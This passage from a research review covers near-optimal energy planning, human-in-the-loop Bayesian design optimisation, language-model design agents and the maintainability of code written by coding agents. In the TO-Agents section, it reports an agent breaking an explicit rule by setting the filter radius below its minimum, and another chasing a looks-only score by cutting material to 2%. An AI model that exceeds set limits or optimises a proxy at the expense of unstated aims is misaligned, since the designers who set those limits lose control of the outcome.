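Running the full model can take hours, which is too long when a minister asks for a plan with less gas. Lau and colleagues therefore run it in advance and then calculate blends of the stored plans. In the example, an equal blend of the half-solar plan and the plan with 25 units of biomass has 62.5 units of wind, 25 of solar and 12.5 of biomass, and costs exactly 5,100. The user can set the proportions herself, or state an objective or a new limit and let a small optimisation find the proportions.

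The researchers demonstrated this on a model of New England with 200 stored plans and a slack of 10%. Each plan had taken about ten minutes to compute, but an ordinary laptop produced 50 blends in 0.03 seconds. When they added a limit on gas capacity, exploring the remaining plans took about two seconds. A stored set can therefore also help when a law changes, provided some of its blends comply.

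The capacities in a blend are exact, but the running costs and emissions are estimates. A blend combines the hourly operation of several systems, which is feasible but usually not the cheapest way to run the new one. The method overestimated total cost by about 3% on average, and by 7% at the high end. These errors are large relative to a slack of 10%, though no blend will exceed the budget. Emissions estimates were mostly within 10% of the correct value and were too low on average. A user who likes a blend should therefore run it through the full model before relying on it.

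Lau and colleagues also let users reduce the slack by blending every plan with the cheapest one. To turn a 10% plan into a 6% plan, the program gives it a weight of 0.6 and the cheapest plan a weight of 0.4. The blended plans always stay within the lower budget, but they can leave out many of the other plans it allows. For example, Neumann and Brown's cheapest system has roughly 750 GW of wind in total. Blending from 10% slack down to 0.5% would show a possible reduction of at most a twentieth of that, or less than 40 GW. At the same 0.5% slack, the full model allowed a reduction of about 200 GW in onshore wind alone.

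### Objections to choosing from a near-optimal set

Planners have no theory for choosing how much slack to allow. DeCarolis and colleagues accept some slack because the model's prices may be wrong and because a more expensive plan may have benefits that the model leaves out. The first reason suggests a slack that matches the error in the prices, and the second suggests one that matches what people would pay for those benefits. These may differ widely, so it is sensible to report results for several slacks, as Neumann and Brown did, and let readers see what each extra per cent of cost makes possible. Somebody must still decide who pays the extra cost, which for a fully renewable Europe is about €25 billion a year at 10% slack.

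The plan that people want may also cost more than the slack allows. Hajikazemi and Steinke cite a 2016 study by Trutnevyte, which found that a country's electricity system had developed very differently from the cheapest path. The alternatives in that study cost up to 23% more than the optimum, according to Neumann and Brown's table, so a slack of 10% would have excluded some. Planners can widen the slack or search directly for what they want, as DeCarolis and colleagues did with solar.

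Neither remedy helps if the model cannot represent the plan. Somebody has to notice the omission and change the model. Neumann and Brown assume that Europe uses about as much electricity as it does today, whatever the price, so their plans do not include the option of using less, at any slack. GE's bracket problem likewise had no way to represent a removable bracket.

A third difficulty is the number of plans. DeCarolis and colleagues warn that even 16 sets of charts can overwhelm an analyst, and they condensed theirs into one summary chart. Other researchers report only what all the plans share, or select a few plans that differ greatly from one another. For example, Pedersen and colleagues report that Lombardi and colleagues generated 500 plans and kept a few. Each method discards information that somebody might have needed. If two plans have similar capacities but only one has turbines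 beside a nature reserve, a program that selects for differences in capacity may discard the better plan.

The most serious objection is that people cannot see an objective in plans that contain no information about it. A list of national wind capacities does not show which villages would hear the turbines. Researchers can calculate some missing quantities afterwards, as Pedersen and colleagues did for land use, self-sufficiency and the time needed to build each plan. But their land-use figure counts offshore turbines as zero, so it would not reflect any objection from fishing crews.

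Calculating a quantity after the plans have been generated also does not ensure that the set includes the plans that do best on it. Neumann and Brown found that electricity generation became more evenly spread across Europe in some plans that avoided new power lines. They acknowledge that even fairer plans may exist within the same budget, because none of their searches looked for fairness. A planner who can calculate fairness should search for it directly. MGA is most useful for wants that people cannot calculate but can recognise in a plan, so the plans must be detailed enough to show whether those wants are met.

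### Do people choose better with alternatives?

Researchers have tested the algorithms much more thoroughly than their effect on the people who are supposed to choose a plan. Neumann and Brown cite surveys suggesting that the public prefers evenly spread electricity generation and may be more willing to take part in the energy transition if generation is spread this way. The surveys support including such plans, but they don't show that seeing hundreds of plans helps anyone find a good one.

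Pickering, Lombardi and Pfenninger presented a set of European energy plans in a public online dashboard in 2022. Users can select plans by nine criteria and see maps of each plan's power generation and new lines. Hajikazemi and Steinke offer MGA-Compass, a graphical tool for exploring near-optimal plans. After reviewing earlier dashboards, Lau and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to find out how to make dashboards effective for communication, education and decisions.

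Lau and colleagues describe a hypothetical negotiation in which a local environmental group asks for the plan that uses the least prime farmland and a climate group limits new gas plants. The two groups then combine their requests to see which plans remain within the budget. The experiments in the paper measured computing time and accuracy.

Research has also found that what people say they want can differ from what they choose, and that both can change with new information. This favours letting people explore plans over asking them once for a list of priorities. Software can also learn preferences from the choices people make between designs. But changing preferences make success hard to judge. A resident who arrives opposed to wind power and leaves supporting a plan with 200 turbines may have discovered what she really wanted, or the selection of plans she saw may have steered her. A useful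 trial would show some residents only the cheapest plan and others a range of alternatives, then ask both groups a year later whether they still supported the plan they had backed.

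## Designers' judgements fed back during optimisation

Energy planners who generate alternatives see them only after the program has finished searching. Designers can give their opinions while an optimiser is still running, and each answer affects which designs it tries next. This is useful when people can recognise what they want but can't put it into a formula, such as a phone stand that looks good. It works only if the designer keeps giving sensible answers and can judge a design from what the program shows her.

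### Learning a hidden score from choices

Most people find it easier to say which of two designs they prefer than to give each a mark out of ten. Preferential Bayesian optimisation relies on such choices. It assumes that every design $x$ has a hidden score $f(x)$ and that the designer perceives each score with some random error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that she picks $a$ over $b$ is

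$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(a) - f(b)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the errors on both designs contribute. Statisticians call this a probit model. If $a$ scores 1 more than $b$ and $\sigma$ is 1, the designer picks $a$ with probability $\Phi(0.71)$, or about 76%. If the difference is 3, she picks it 98% of the time.

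The program then uses Bayes' rule to infer the scores from the choices. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities that $a$ is one point better or one point worse than $b$. After the designer picks $a$ once, the probability that $a$ is better is 76%. If she picks $a$ again, it rises to 91%, and if she picks $b$ instead, it returns to 50%. Inverse reward design makes a similar inference from an objective that somebody has written down.

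Nobody can compare every possible design, so the program also has to generalise. It usually does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats similar designs as likely to have similar scores. For each design the designer has not seen, the model gives an expected score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for its uncertainty. Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024), in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, describe a common rule for deciding what to try next, called expected improvement:

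$$\text{EI}(x) = (\mu - f^*)\,\Phi(z) + s\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - f^*}{s}$$

Here $f^*$ is the best score so far and $\phi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$. Suppose the best score is 1. A small variation on the favourite has an expected score of 1.1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, so its expected improvement is 0.11. An unfamiliar shape has an expected score of 0.8 but an uncertainty of 1, so its expected improvement is 0.31. The program tries the unfamiliar shape next, even though the designer will probably like it less.

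Savage and del Rio Chanona apply the rule to quantities that engineers can measure. When scores are hidden, a simple approach is to pair the chosen design with the current favourite. A pair is informative when it is uncertain which design has the higher score. A pair adds little information when the program can already predict the winner. It also adds little when the two designs are nearly identical, because the choice between them is then mostly chance.

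The hidden score has no natural unit, because doubling every score and $\sigma$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A score of 2 therefore does not mean that a design is twice as good as one with a score of 1, and an engineer cannot work out from the scores how many extra grams the designer would accept for a better-looking bracket. To find that out, the program must show the designer options that differ in weight and include their weights.

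Researchers have mostly used the method to adjust how things look. Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques*, cite early work by Brochu and colleagues, who used a gallery of examples to find the settings that gave an animation the look a user wanted.

### Letting an expert choose the next experiment

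Engineers can also use an expert's choices to direct a search without treating them as evidence about a hidden score. In Savage and del Rio Chanona's method, the expert chooses which experiment to run, and the program learns only from the measured result. Each round has four steps:

1. The program finds the design with the highest expected improvement.
2. It adds several alternatives that also have high expected improvement but differ from the first design and from one another.
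3. The expert sees pictures and predicted results for all of them and picks one.
4. The engineers run that experiment and update the model.

In step 2, the program measures variety by taking the determinant of a matrix that records how similar the designs are. For two designs with similarity $r$, the determinant is $1 - r^2$. Near-copies with a similarity of 0.99 score 0.02, and two quite different designs with a similarity of 0.2 score 0.96. The program balances variety against expected improvement. Without the variety term, the alternatives would all be copies of the first design, and the expert would have nothing to choose between.

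Savage and del Rio Chanona first tested the method with simulated experts of varying quality. On two-variable problems with exact measurements, an expert choosing from four options had to pick the best one 75% of the time to beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation. When random errors amounted to 5% of the function's range, an expert who chose at random did as well as the ordinary method, and at 10% did better. Random choices help here because they make the program explore more widely. More options per round sped up the search for most experts, but gave a misguided expert more chances to choose badly.

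Six postgraduate chemical engineers then tried the method on two simulated problems, a coiled-tube reactor and a process that grows cyanobacteria to make a pigment. On average they found better solutions than ordinary Bayesian optimisation did, though their lead on the reactor shrank as the search went on. On the pigment problem, much of the advantage came before the first round, when participants could choose up to eight starting points. They mostly chose sensible patterns, such as a constant or steadily rising supply of light. The experiment therefore shows that their knowledge was useful, but not how much of the benefit came from choosing between options later.

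The participants' remarks also reveal a problem for any program that learns from choices. One participant deliberately picked an option they expected to be bad, because the program would otherwise keep recommending it. Another wanted to reject all the options. In Savage and del Rio Chanona's method, a deliberately bad choice uses up one experiment, and the measured result corrects the model. In preferential Bayesian optimisation, the program would treat the same choice as evidence that the designer liked the bad design.

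### Performance and the sense of control

Chan and colleagues studied how designers are affected when an optimiser takes over the search. They asked 40 novice designers to tune a virtual hand that stretches so that people in virtual reality can touch objects beyond their real reach. Four settings determined how the hand stretched and how the controller vibrated near a target. The aims were to touch targets quickly and overshoot them as little as possible.

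Half the designers moved sliders themselves for up to an hour. The other half tested 40 designs proposed by a Bayesian optimiser and then chose three from the resulting Pareto front.

| Result | Designer in charge | Optimiser in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Average overshoot | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Average time per target | 1,120 ms | 1,185 ms |
| Designs tried | 271 | 40 |
| Time spent | 52 minutes | 78 minutes |
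| Rating for expressiveness | 44.9 | 23.0 |
| Rating for effort | 24.9 | 13.7 |

The difference in time per target was not statistically significant. The designers in charge tried far more designs but covered less of the available range, because many spent their time fine-tuning an early idea. Those who followed the optimiser reported less mental effort, but much less control over the process and less ownership of the result. They were about as satisfied with their final designs as the other group.

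Participants tested their final designs themselves, so some of the optimiser group's extra accuracy may have come from practice. By then, each member of that group had touched 1,440 targets in formal tests, compared with about 450 for each member of the other group, though the other group had also done many informal tests.

The optimiser in this study received only the measured speed and overshoot. One participant wanted the vibration to start closer to the target but had no way to tell the optimiser. In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction*, Niwa, Koyama and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem by letting designers type requests. In each round, a Bayesian optimiser proposes eight candidates. A language model reads the designer's request, selects the candidate that fits it best and explains why. The designer can still adjust the settings by hand.

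In their first study, 18 people with experience of interface design or software adjusted web pages in three ways: by hand, with the optimiser alone, and with the language system. The language system gave them a stronger sense of control than the optimiser, and 12 of the 18 preferred it to both alternatives. But the optimiser alone found clearly better trade-offs between the two measured aims. Niwa and colleagues suggest this is because the candidate that best fits a request is not always the one the optimiser ranks highest. The language system's advantage over manual adjustment was not statistically significant.

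A second study, with 12 other people, compared typed requests with an earlier system in which designers mark regions that the optimiser must avoid. Typing took less mental effort, but marking regions gave people more control. The two systems produced designs of similar quality. Trust was not significantly higher in the system that gave explanations, and some participants were unsure how closely that system was following their instructions.

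About 91% of the typed requests in the two studies described a result, such as higher accuracy, and relatively few mentioned a setting. Describing results suits people who know what they want but not how to get it. But the language model can only choose among the eight candidates, which the optimiser generates without using the request. When a participant asked for a score of at least 80 on one objective, the suggestion did not quite match. A request for a page that is easier to maintain would have even less influence, because no measured objective would lead the optimiser towards such pages. The studies could not test this because they used simple formulas in place of real users, and the formulas already included every aim that counted.

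Saadi and Yang (2023), in *Observations on the implications of generative design tools on design process*, noticed that generative design tools mainly accept numbers, so designers take appearance into account indirectly and in their own ways. In experiments at MIT, described in *The effect of targeting both quantitative and qualitative objectives in generative design*, Saadi, Chong and Yang (2024) had 34 participants complete a design task with both a measurable aim and a qualitative one, with and without a generative design tool. The designs made with the tool varied more in appearance and covered a wider range of results on the objectives. Participants said they could leave the measurable aim to the tool and concentrate on the qualitative one.

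Greater variety did not necessarily lead people to better designs, and delegating a measurable aim does not guarantee a better score on it. Still, the participants' remarks are more positive than those of Chan and colleagues' novices, one of whom felt like an employee of the optimiser. The tasks were too different for a firm comparison, but designers may be less bothered by losing control of the search if they still have an important judgement to make.

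### One comment and a team of agents

The system in *TO-Agents* asks for much less of the designer's time. She writes a technical description of the problem, sees the first optimised shape and makes one comment on it. In the experiments, she asked for a more branching, tree-like structure. Language-model agents then work without her:

- A model that can read images looks at the shape from six sides and proposes new settings for the topology optimiser.
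- The optimiser produces a new shape.
- A second, larger language model gives the shapes a score from 1 to 5 for how richly they branch.
- The first model reads the scores and the earlier attempts, and tries again from the best one so far.

The researchers ran this process ten times each for a beam and a phone stand, with four revisions per run. They counted a run as a success if it produced at least one design that matched the designer's request. A human designer, whom the paper does not identify, made that decision. The language-model judge provided the scores during the runs, and four other people later rated the same pictures using the judge's instructions.

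| | Phone stand | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Judge's average score, first design to last | 2.5 to 3.5 | 3.3 to 3.1 |
| Judge and a human rater gave the same score | 32% | 20% |
| Two human raters gave the same score | 40–66% | 40–46% |

As a baseline, the researchers removed the pictures and the record of earlier attempts, so the first model had to choose settings blind. Only one of ten phone-stand runs then succeeded, and the beam runs also did worse. The agents evidently need some feedback, but the baseline does not show whether the pictures or the record mattered more. The researchers did not compare the agents with an engineer adjusting the settings by hand. With only ten runs, six successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%.

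The judge's agreement with the human raters on the beam was no better than chance. It tended to give middling scores to designs that people considered bad. In one failed phone-stand run, it gave its highest score to a shape that the designer found disorderly. The system sends the design that the judge scores highest to the 3D printer, whether or not the designer would have chosen it.

Some failures came from faulty engineering knowledge. In one run, the agent increased the filter radius setting to make branches thinner, but a larger radius makes them thicker. After two poor scores, it identified the mistake and recovered. In another run, the agent changed six settings at once after a good result, and the score fell from 4 to 1. The researchers had told the agents never to set the filter radius below 1.5, but one agent tried 1.0 and then 0.5 before it followed the rule. Another requested a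 feature that the optimiser did not have and never detected that the request had no effect.

In one of the successful runs, the agent reduced the share of the space that could contain material from 15% to 2%, because less material usually means thinner branches. The optimiser still made each stand as stiff as the available material allowed, but a stand with less than a seventh of the original material will normally bend much more. The judge's instructions covered only appearance, and no one had decided how much stiffness to give up for branches. The researchers printed several of the highest-scoring stands to check that they were sound, after another agent had added a solid base, a back support and a lip. The reported scores do not measure how much weight a stand could hold.

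### Tired, inconsistent and changing judges

The probit model allows for random mistakes, but correcting for them takes more questions. If a tired designer's error $\sigma$ doubles from 1 to 2, she picks the better of two designs one point apart only 64% of the time. The program then needs nearly four times as many questions to identify the better design with the same confidence, and the extra questions tire her further. In Chan and colleagues' study, most participants who followed the optimiser said they enjoyed the later rounds less.

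A program can limit this problem by stopping early, asking fewer but more informative questions, or leaving routine judgements to a model. *TO-Agents* leaves these judgements to a model, and its results for the beam show the risk. Having the designer check the model's judgements every few rounds would be a reasonable compromise.

With a difference of 1 and a $\sigma$ of 1, a designer who sees the same pair twice will contradict herself about 36% of the time even if her preferences stay the same. A single reversal is therefore weak evidence that they have changed. Repeating several early comparisons later in the session would give better evidence, but it requires more questions.

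If several people judge the designs, there may be no consistent score that fits their combined choices. Suppose an inspector ranks three brackets A, B, C, a mechanic ranks them B, C, A, and a stylist ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A program that pooled their choices would treat this disagreement as noise, but the three people need to settle it among themselves.

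The standard model also assumes that the hidden score stays fixed, whereas people often form their preferences by looking at designs. One participant in Niwa and colleagues' study expected more advertisements to lower a page's user ratings. The system suggested adding some, the ratings barely fell, and the participant revised that belief. This could be a useful discovery in a real project, but here the ratings came from a formula that researchers had invented, so what the participant learned might be false of real users.

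The order of the questions may also matter. If a designer prefers a lattice in the first few pairs, the program will tend to show her more lattices, and she may never see the solid bracket she would have liked better. Expected improvement partly offsets this by favouring designs the program has little data on. People who search on their own can also get stuck on an early idea, as the novices with sliders did, so a program that occasionally shows unfamiliar designs may still give the designer a broader view than searching alone would.

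### Wants that a picture cannot show

Like people choosing among energy plans, even a tireless and perfectly consistent designer cannot take account of something she isn't shown. If the pictures don't show the cost of repairs, asking her more questions about them won't help. If looks and ease of repair conflict, consulting her may make the result worse. She may prefer a smooth cover that hides its fasteners in every comparison, and the program will then search for covers that hide them even better. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the learned score is another proxy that omits an attribute.

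Savage and del Rio Chanona showed participants predicted results beside each option, and engineers could likewise have a program display estimated yearly repair hours beside each bracket. But engineers who can calculate that estimate can put it directly into the optimisation, as with fairness in energy plans.

When only people with the right experience would notice a requirement, such as room for a wrench, who judges the designs matters more than which algorithm is used. A mechanic may judge access more reliably on a full-size printed model than on a screen, but she can't tell from any model what a spare part will cost in fifteen years.

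The speed of feedback also limits how much judges can learn. Savage and del Rio Chanona's participants saw the result of each choice before making the next, so they could correct a mistaken belief within the session. Designers learn about repair costs far too late to correct their choices in this way.

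## Maintainability of code written by AI agents

Software is a good place to measure what happens when an objective leaves out maintainability. A researcher can have someone change a program and learn within hours how difficult it is to change, whereas the repair costs of a mechanical product take longer to become clear. Much of the recent evidence concerns coding agents, which are AI systems that edit a software project and run its tests with little human help. Their developers often train them on a reward that depends only on whether the code passes tests.

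### How tests train and score an agent

A typical benchmark gives the agent an open-source project as it was before its developers fixed a particular problem, along with a description of the problem. The benchmark then runs tests, which are short programs that each run part of the software and check the result. These include tests that failed before the developers' fix and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. The agent solves the task if every test passes.

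Training uses the same kind of check. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, and a training program makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. In the version that Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, attempt $i$ earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Its influence on training is

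$$A_i = R_i - \bar R$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward of all the attempts at that task. If four of eight attempts pass, each of the four has an influence of 0.5 and each failure has an influence of −0.5. A three-line fix and a 300-line tangle that pass the same tests both get 0.5. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, identifies this inability to tell good solutions from merely correct ones as a problem for future work. Maintainability is an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense, and nothing in the reward protects it.

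*Research Update*, published in August 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, examined what tests miss. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers then read 15 of its solutions and judged that none was ready for the project to accept. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting faults. The researchers estimated that a passing solution would take 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original developers needed for an average task. Four solutions are a very small sample, and both projects have high standards.

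Tests can also misjudge the behaviour they do check. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark on which pass rates had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests accept incomplete fixes, while others reject correct solutions for lacking details that were not in the instructions.

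### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

In March 2026 METR published a larger study using project maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches (sets of code changes) that AI agents had written for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They received each patch as a pull request, the usual way to propose a change to a project, and did not know whether a person or an AI had written it. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of these patches.

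Reviewers are not always consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to adjust for this, which turns 34% into 50%.

The models' acceptance rates averaged 34.9 percentage points below their test scores before this correction and 24.2 points below after it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks but satisfied the maintainers on only about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

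The correction assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. METR acknowledges that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches. If so, 68% is too high and the corrected gap is too wide. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

The maintainers gave their main reason for each rejection:

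- The code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.
- The patch broke other code.
- The patch did not solve the problem, or had bugs, although it passed the tests.

Only the first of these is mainly about maintainability, so code that is hard to maintain accounts for only part of the 24-point shortfall. The reasons for failure also differed between models. Claude 4 Opus satisfied the maintainers only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches failed only on code quality, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

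METR stresses that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises code after a reviewer comments on it. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot write acceptable code, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the problems. The gap also appeared to widen by 9.6 points a year, but this trend is weak. Counting only models that led the field at their release reduces it to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

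A maintainer who rejects clumsy code is predicting that it will cause trouble later. Researchers have to change the code to test that prediction.

### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents write programs from scratch and then extend them as the specification changes. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 steps called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic corrections, and three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the first version will have to rewrite much of it.

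At each checkpoint the agent sees the new specification and its own earlier code, but not the tests or its earlier conversation. The specification covers only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the internal structure and has to work with that structure at later checkpoints.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decay. The first is structural erosion, the concentration of complicated logic in a few functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with each branch. Every function $f$ gets a mass,

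$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

where SLOC is its number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose a program has one large function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten small functions of 25 lines each with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 0.5. An agent then adds a feature by writing ten more branches and 44 lines into the large function. Its mass rises to 360 and erosion to 0.64. Putting the feature into new small functions would have lowered erosion.

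The other measure is verbosity, the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing.

None of the 15 models passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This standard is strict because a mistake at one checkpoint also counts against all later ones until the agent fixes it. When only core features counted, GPT 5.5 passed 66.8% of checkpoints.

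Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function of a program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop, which repeated the same two branches for each of seven options because the agent never wrote a shared helper.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the GitHub projects, while verbosity averaged 0.44 and 0.19 respectively. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the GitHub projects. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the researchers wrote their rules for detecting wasteful code partly to catch habits they had seen in agents' code. The agents were also building new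 tools under rapidly changing specifications, whereas many of the GitHub projects were mature.

The researchers then tried to improve quality by prompting. One prompt listed wordy and over-engineered patterns to avoid. The table compares it with the ordinary prompt, which only told the agent to solve the problem and keep track of software dependencies.

| Model | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
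|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% → 11.2% | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% → 9.2% | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% → 9.2% | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The code started cleaner but generally still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, except for GPT 5.4's, which improved. Another prompt, which made the agent write a plan first, reduced erosion by less and lowered the share of checkpoints passed by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Some of these losses may be due to chance, because Orlanski and colleagues compare the new prompts with each model's best run on the ordinary prompt.

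It is also unclear how much the cleaner code helped. Erosion had almost no correlation with passing the next checkpoint (−0.018), while the number of lines had a correlation of −0.212. Erosion correlated slightly with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.167), but the number of lines correlated much more strongly (0.502). An agent could therefore halve its erosion score without making the next change noticeably easier.

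### The same change on human and agent code

A more direct test is to give one agent the same task twice, once on human-written code and once on agent-written code. Two teams ran this test in 2026 and reached different conclusions.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) introduce a framework called CodeThread. They take a benchmark task, delete the bodies of the relevant functions and ask an agent to rewrite them from a description. They keep the result only if it passes all the existing tests and does not already solve the benchmark's problem. An agent then tries to solve that problem, once with the rewritten functions and once with the developers' originals.

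The table shows how many percentage points fewer (−) or more (+) of these follow-on problems each model solved on agent code. It covers the 406 tasks on which all four models could be compared.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
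| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The FeatBench row covers 16 tasks, so a single task changes the result by 6 points. With every task weighted equally, the four models scored on average about 5.5 points lower on agent code than on human code. GLM 4.7 scored nearly 10 points lower, while GPT-5 solved the same number of problems on both.

Each run was done only once, so some of the differences are due to chance. But chance alone would favour human and AI code equally often. Across all the data, the human code did better in about 292 of the 454 comparisons where the outcomes differed.

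Patel and colleagues found that differences between the versions in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors predicted which version would do better, while cyclomatic complexity, length and two other standard measures of the inherited code did not. Such differences raised the odds that only the human version succeeded by a factor of 1.83. For example, the developers' function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's function continues with an empty value and reports no error. The existing tests may never try that case, so both versions pass them. These differences are only part of the explanation. A language model that examined the failures linked the failing test directly to such a difference in about a fifth of cases.

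*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) uses real sequences of changes. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. An agent does the second and third tasks twice, once after the developers' own earlier changes and once after its own. Hidden tests check each task, and the developers' changes pass all the accumulated tests at every step, except for a few tests that a later change deliberately made obsolete.

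Across 1,996 comparisons, agents' success rate on new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes. The gap grew to 14.0 points when Pan and colleagues also required the tests from all earlier tasks to pass. They then separated the cases by whether the code the agent inherited passed those tests. The percentages below use the stricter requirement.

| State of the agent's inherited code | Comparisons | Success on developers' code | Success on the agent's own code |
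|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Where the earlier tests passed, agents did slightly better on their own code. The advantage was 2.7 points after Pan and colleagues removed tasks that the earlier work had already solved and a few they could not check.

The 1.9% is less surprising given that an agent that inherits a failing test must fix the failure without being told about it, as well as do the new task. But even when only the new task was counted, agents solved it 7.6 percentage points less often in these cases. In one sequence, an agent had to make a program read text as though it came from a file. It split the text into lines and lost the line endings, which failed a hidden test. In the next task, the same agent found its own faulty logic and copied it, although it had solved that task when it started from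 the developers' code.

### What could reconcile the two studies

| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain |
|---|---|---|
| First task | Rewrite emptied functions | Make a real change from the project's history |
| Later tasks | One | Two |
| Material | 1,377 tasks, 78 projects, 10 languages | 100 sequences, 50 projects, Python only |
| Size of a change | Follow-on: 6 functions in 3 files on average | 17 lines in one file (median) |
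| Inherited code | Must pass all existing tests | Any, then sorted by whether earlier tests pass |
| Models | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Agent software | SWE-Agent | Five systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands |
| Average loss on agent code | About 5.5 points | 5.6 points |
| Loss when the tests pass | About 5.5 points | None found |

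The average losses are almost identical, but they cannot have the same cause. CodeThread's filter removes code that fails existing tests before the comparison, so inherited test failures do not explain its average loss of 5.5 points.

The most likely explanation is that passing the tests means different things in the two studies. A CodeThread agent writes whole functions from scratch, and the project's tests check only part of what those functions do. The functions can handle errors in many different ways that the tests don't check. In SWE-Maintain, a typical change is 17 lines, so most of the surrounding code still comes from the developers. Its hidden tests also check exactly what the earlier task asked for.

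SWE-Maintain nevertheless contains a case like CodeThread's. An agent had to make a scheduling program work with Python 3. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that its task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later code relied on the developers' definitions, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version.

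The benchmarks may also exaggerate CodeThread's loss. If a follow-on test requires the exact error that the developers' code raises, an agent that inherits code raising a different but reasonable error will fail, even though that code is no harder to maintain. OpenAI found overly strict tests of this general kind in SWE-Bench Pro, which supplied well over half of the 406 tasks and showed the largest loss.

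The size of the tasks probably matters too. In CodeThread, the average loss was 4.1 points for bug fixes and 8.2 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Pan and colleagues excluded pure refactoring from their tasks. GPT-5's overall result suggests that the choice of model matters at least as much. Both of SWE-Maintain's models are newer than GPT-5.

SWE-Maintain does not rule out a moderate loss. On the new task alone, agents that inherited passing code did 1.1 points worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better. Agents in the own-code runs did 1.8 points better on the first task, where both runs start from identical code, so some of their later 2.7-point advantage may be luck.

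Running the same models through both designs would help to settle the matter. Researchers could also add tests of error handling to CodeThread's filter. If the loss then shrank, most of it would have come from untested behaviour, and better tests could prevent it. If the loss stayed the same, the structure of the code would be a more plausible cause.

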